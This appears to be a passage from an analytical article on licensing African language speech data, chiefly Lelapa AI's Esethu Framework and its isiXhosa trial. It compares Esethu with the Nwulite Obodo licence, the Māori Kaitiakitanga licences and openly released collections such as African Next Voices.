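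But village leaders may uphold customs that exclude women, and some interviewees in the 2023 study complained that official language boards act as gatekeepers and slow the creation of new words. Chair admits she doesn't know who owns a language. Participatory research can at least bring the disagreement into the open before anyone collects the data, while a visiting researcher in a hurry might never notice it.

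### Google and the other sponsors

CASTAC notes that major technology companies often support African language projects such as Masakhane. The 2020 paper had authors at Google, Amazon and the South Korean internet company Naver, and Google Cloud gave a grant towards the computing. Google was also a main sponsor of the Oshiwambo workshop, and two of the five authors on the Oshiwambo paper worked at Google and Microsoft.

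None of this makes the work parachute research. Nekoto and colleagues reply that experienced foreign researchers taught members to build models, and the members taught them about African languages in return. The members also chose which languages to work on. Masakhane will put companies in touch with African researchers and businesses, but it believes that companies should hire Africans to develop products for African languages.

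The harder problem is what a sponsor can do with the results. Masakhane lists openness and data sovereignty among its values, and says that Africans should keep ultimate ownership of their data and know how it is used. But once anyone can freely download a dataset, its creators have little chance of finding out what Google or anyone else does with it.

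## The Esethu Framework: paid data creation and a licence that charges outsiders

Abbott wants organisations to pay people to create data for a particular use. "Instead of scraping it, let's make it," she told the QCon audience. The organisations would then charge some of the companies that want a copy.

Her example is Lelapa's call-centre software, for which former agents and paid callers act out calls. She explained on the InfoQ podcast that before recording anything, the company works out whom the software has to understand. A product for Johannesburg needs callers of the right ages, and it has to work equally well for men and women. When the model makes mistakes on a client's real calls, staff look for what the training data lacks, such as background noise, and add it.

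Everyone on the acted recordings knows their purpose and was paid, which is a clear improvement on scraping. The method is slow and expensive, as Abbott admits, and a paid caller probably sounds less upset than a customer whose phone has just stopped working. It also suits narrow products much better than general chatbots, because nobody could pay people to act out the trillions of words that a large model is trained on.

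### From a recording to a fee and back

The Esethu Framework is a plan for making this kind of work pay for itself. Lelapa developed it with Way With Words, a company that collects and transcribes speech, and the Data Science for Social Impact laboratory in Pretoria. Local linguists prepare a text, native speakers record it, and the organisers release the recordings under the Esethu License. A local partner spends the licence fees from foreign companies on more recordings, which it can also license.

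The licence has two parts. For research and other non-commercial work, Rajab and colleagues use the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Anyone may copy and adapt the data if they credit its creators, make no commercial use of it and publish any adaptation on the same terms. A company that wants to build a product needs a separate commercial licence from the data partner, which waives the fee for African companies. Abbott called the fee small, but the published extracts don't include a price.

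A company counts as African if it has its headquarters in Africa or if Africans own most of it. Organisations that fail both tests can ask for a waiver if they have real ties to the continent. Lelapa qualifies through its Johannesburg headquarters, however many foreign investors it takes on. A foreign company might try to qualify by setting up a subsidiary with its headquarters in Nairobi. The ownership test is unclear, because elsewhere in the paper Rajab and colleagues require only that the largest shareholding be African. A company with 30% African ownership could pass that version if no other group held more. The full commercial contract may close these gaps, but only extracts are public.

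A company that ignored the licence altogether would be harder to catch, and one that quietly trained on a few hours of isiXhosa would probably get away with it. Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, doubt how well non-commercial terms can protect training data, since it is hard to track once it has gone into a model. Marivate has this doubt even though he wants such licences to work, having co-written the Esethu paper.

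### The isiXhosa trial

The first dataset under the licence is in isiXhosa, which has about 8 million native speakers in South Africa and 11 million second-language speakers. Four men and four women recorded themselves reading articles from *Vuk'uzenzele*, a South African government magazine. They produced ten hours of speech, most of them using laptops at home and one using a mobile phone. Some read numbers in English out of habit, so the organisers asked them to use the isiXhosa words. Rajab and colleagues say they paid a fair market rate but do not give the amount.

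They then used the recordings to improve a speech-recognition model. Ten passes through the training recordings lowered its word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

This is a useful gain from less than eight hours of training speech, but the test was small. It used 40 minutes of audio from two speakers, or roughly 2,600 words, so the model made about 120 fewer mistakes. Rajab and colleagues also tried five and fifteen passes, which gave 33.5% and 32.1%, and highlighted the best of the three test scores. Choosing the score this way slightly overstates the gain, although all three versions beat the original. The test speakers did not appear in the training data, which makes the comparison fairer, but they read from the same magazine, and nobody tested the model on conversation.

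The model was Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech, which covers more than 1,000 languages and already handled isiXhosa. The trial again combined a small amount of carefully collected African data with a free model from a large American company. It showed that the recordings were good enough to train on, but it could not show whether the licence would raise money, because the model would have learned just as much from the same ten hours under any other licence.

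### The projected growth to 893 hours

Rajab and colleagues project how licence fees could expand the dataset. They assume that fees in the first month equal 1% of the original dataset's cost, that this monthly income grows by 20% each quarter, and that all of it funds new recordings. Within twelve months, they write, the dataset could grow from 10 hours to 893.

Those assumptions produce nothing like 893 hours. The fees add up as follows, as a share of the original cost:

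| Quarter | Fees per month | Fees per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00% | 3.00% |
| Second | 1.20% | 3.60% |
| Third | 1.44% | 4.32% |
| Fourth | 1.73% | 5.18% |
| Whole year | | 16.1% |

If each new hour costs as much as an original one, fees equal to 16.1% of the original cost would buy about 1.6 hours, bringing the dataset to 11.6 hours by the end of the year. Even if the 20% increase came every month, the fees would total about 40% of the original cost and buy four hours. To reach 893 hours on the stated income, each new hour would have to cost roughly 1/550 as much as each of the first ten. Some early costs, such as drafting the licence, would not recur, but speakers and transcribers would still need to be paid.

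The version in the July 2025 conference proceedings repeats the projection and adds no assumption that would explain the gap. It also gives the growth as "approximately 50-fold", although an increase from 10 hours to 893 is 89-fold. The chart may have come from a spreadsheet with other inputs, but as published, the projection is not evidence that the framework can support itself.

In her talk, Abbott described the projection almost as if it had happened. She said that people licensed the data for a small fee and that "after a couple of months, we're able to hire a full-time transcriber", with 100 voices captured, followed by a second transcriber and later four. These are the projection's milestones, with one transcriber at 100 speakers, two at 300 and four at 700. She also said, more accurately, that "we were able to show" what would happen if the fees went back into data, but a listener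 could easily have thought that Lelapa had already hired these people.

The talk came in the same month as the company's announcement, which *A Global First* (Shikwambane, 2025) dates to 16 April. Neither that announcement nor the paper reports any income from the licence, and no paying customer seems to have come forward since.

### Who owns the recordings

The legal terms give speakers much less ownership and control than public descriptions of the framework suggest. Rajab and colleagues write that ownership of the datasets "remains with the native-speaking communities". In another version of the announcement, also titled *A Global First*, Lelapa AI promises African communities "greater control over their linguistic data".

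Speakers permanently assign their recordings to the dataset's creators. They keep their moral rights, which usually include the right to be credited, and can use South African privacy law to ask for corrections or limits on use. But they have no vote on who gets a licence or at what price. All proceeds from the commercial contract go to one of its two parties, which the published extracts call only "Party A". Rajab and colleagues say the curators "remain stewards of the dataset".

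Party A must spend the fees on producing more isiXhosa data, or data in another African language if both parties agree, and cannot treat them as profit. Ordinary open licences contain no such obligation. But the eight original speakers get no share of the fees unless somebody hires them again. The Oshiwambo team had wanted its participants to share in any such income.

A diagram of the framework includes "community representatives" who ensure that benefits are distributed fairly. Rajab and colleagues do not explain who these people are or who chooses them. The earlier version of the paper describes no consent procedure or community vote. The conference version adds only the terms on which speakers hand over their recordings.

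Copyright law is part of the difficulty. Melissa Omino, who directs an intellectual-property research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, explains in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* that whoever records a speaker owns the copyright in the recording. The speaker therefore has nothing to license unless a contract changes this, and the Esethu terms confirm that the copyright belongs to whoever makes the recording.

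Rajab and colleagues considered giving speakers more formal power. A cooperative could own the data, or a trustee could hold it on the community's behalf, but they argue that both require more legal and administrative work than many language communities can manage. This is persuasive for ten hours of speech, since running elections among millions of isiXhosa speakers would cost far more than the dataset. It is a good reason to let a company look after the recordings, but that arrangement should be called stewardship rather than "community ownership". Abbott made a more modest claim at QCon, where she said that the licence keeps the data within the continent and the "ecosystem that we care about", a phrase that describes African researchers and companies fairly well.

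The Esethu License offers none of the community protections that Omino wants. In IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025), a session at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, she called ownership and consent "two completely different things". She wants developers to consult a community before asking individuals to sign, and to return for permission before sharing the data further. She also wants communities to be able to veto harmful uses and take their data elsewhere.

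### Nwulite Obodo and the Māori licences

Two earlier efforts inspired the Esethu License, and both define insiders and outsiders differently. African lawyers and computer scientists wrote the first, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License. "Nwulite Obodo" is Igbo for raising or developing a community. According to CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, people in developing countries may use, change and share the data there without paying royalties. Users from richer countries have to negotiate a payment or some other benefit.

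A Brazilian startup could build a product from Nwulite Obodo data for free, but would owe a fee under Esethu because it isn't African. A German university doing pure research would pay nothing under Esethu but would owe a fee under Nwulite Obodo, which, according to Rajab and colleagues' comparison of the licences, charges users outside developing countries even for non-commercial work. If the main worry is companies making money from other people's speech, Esethu's rule fits better, though Nwulite Obodo takes more account of poverty outside Africa.

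Esethu fees must pay for more data, whereas the Nwulite Obodo licence leaves the benefit open to negotiation and does not require money. Omino told the forum that communities she had consulted wanted something lasting that everybody could use, and that royalties did not quite provide this. More recordings might not provide it either. Maseno University in Kenya used the Nwulite Obodo licence for Dholuo datasets in 2025, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*.

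The second model is New Zealand's Kaitiakitanga licences, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. According to Rajab and colleagues, nobody may use the data without permission, Māori custodians can veto any use, and the same terms bind anything made from the data. In the comparison, these licences rate above Esethu for both the power of data creators and data sovereignty. But a researcher who has to ask before every project will do fewer projects. Esethu leaves out the veto so that researchers can start work immediately.

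### African Next Voices and the case for open release

While Lelapa was promoting a licence for ten hours of speech, a much larger project, African Next Voices, was giving its recordings away. It collected about 9,000 hours in 2025, with teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye et al., 2025) describes the South African part, which has 3,000 hours in seven languages. Participants signed consent contracts, recorded about an hour each and were paid. Anyone may use the dataset, including commercially, as long as they credit its creators.

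The collection includes 504 hours of isiXhosa from 485 speakers, about 50 times as much as the Esethu dataset. Much of it is unscripted, and some of the project's scripts came from the same government magazine. A foreign company that wants isiXhosa speech now has very little reason to pay for Esethu's ten hours of scripted speech. Three of the people behind the free collection, Marivate, Dale Dunbar and Graham Morrissey, also helped write the Esethu paper.

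Marivate and colleagues say that they chose an open licence because they wanted openness, but that the choice "underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses" for African data. They praise both Esethu and Nwulite Obodo as a fairer direction. They also ask users not to clone the speakers' voices, but because the licence allows use for any purpose, that request may have little legal force beyond existing privacy law. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a collection in five Kenyan languages under the same licence, adds a request form so its creators can at least see who is using the data.

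When Marivate and colleagues increased a model's training data from 50 to 250 hours of isiXhosa, its word error rate fell from 39.6% to 24.2%. These scores come from a different model and harder recordings, so they don't show whether the Esethu data is better or worse. But they suggest that a speaker who wants software to understand isiXhosa gains more from a large free dataset than from a small one with fairer terms.

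The Gates Foundation and Meta paid for the South African recordings. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's paper on speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, lists African Next Voices among the projects Meta funded. In a sense Meta did what Abbott asks of foreign companies by helping to pay Africans to create data. It paid before the recording started, and everyone else got the data too. So far, this kind of funding has produced far more paid work for isiXhosa speakers than licence fees have.

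Abbott objects to relying on such money because it can stop. She told the QCon audience about friends whose aid work had suffered when the United States cut its funding, and said that 90% of African non-governmental organisations depend on international funders. "What we actually need is a sustainable business," she said. Her warning about grants is fair, but a business needs customers, and they are harder to find when similar data is free. A licence fee has a better chance with data that no donor has funded, such as acted calls for a particular industry. NaijaVoices, a Nigerian project with more than 1,800 hours of audio, also gives researchers free access and asks commercial users for an agreement that supports the speakers. Meta has also funded new datasets through NaijaVoices, so charging for commercial use does not necessarily deter large companies.

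### The dispute over CC0

The Internet Governance Forum session covered CC0, an even more permissive option under which a dataset's creators give up their rights and do not require credit. Common Voice, the Mozilla Foundation's huge collection of donated speech, uses it. Elikplim Sabblah, who advises on AI policy in Ghana for a German development programme, argued that proverbs and stories in African traditions belong to the whole community, so the data and models should be open to everyone. He was also willing to try other licences. His argument supports sharing within a community more clearly than sharing with a company on another continent, which has none of a community member's obligations.

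There is also a more practical case for openness. Okorie and Marivate credit it with helping African researchers build on each other's work, and report that KenCorpus, a Kenyan collection, has been downloaded more than 500,000 times. Users didn't have to prove where their company's shareholders lived to download it. Abbott's own Masakhane began as a completely open project, and might not have grown as fast otherwise.

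But the same article describes a drawback of openness. People in East Africa donated their voices to a Masakhane project whose licence allows commercial use, so a company can sell them products built from their own speech. Omino told the forum that a free-for-all also discourages local investment, because larger companies will "thoroughly thrash" the local ones in the market. Even Mozilla has taken an interest in alternatives to open licences. Its foundation commissioned *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing*, in which Tarkowski (2026) writes that open frameworks have failed to deal with the unequal power of the people who share and use data.

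Charging only outsiders rests on the assumption that insiders will treat speakers better, which is not guaranteed. Deshni Govender, a South African speaker at the forum, pointed out that extractive practices also happen between Africans, "under the guise of open collaboration". Under the Esethu License, a Johannesburg company could use the recordings for free and still charge isiXhosa speakers as much for its product as an American company would.

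The strongest argument against open release is that users have unequal computing power. Open licences ignore this because, as Rajab and colleagues argue, they treat all users as equals. In *Swivuriso*, for example, Marivate and colleagues had 3,000 hours of speech but ran their experiments on a machine with two high-end processors, and had to stop training before their models had finished improving. Meta can download the same recordings and train for longer. The Esethu License would make Meta pay to use them, but its contract reserves all the fees for more data, so the Pretoria researchers couldn't spend the money on another processor.
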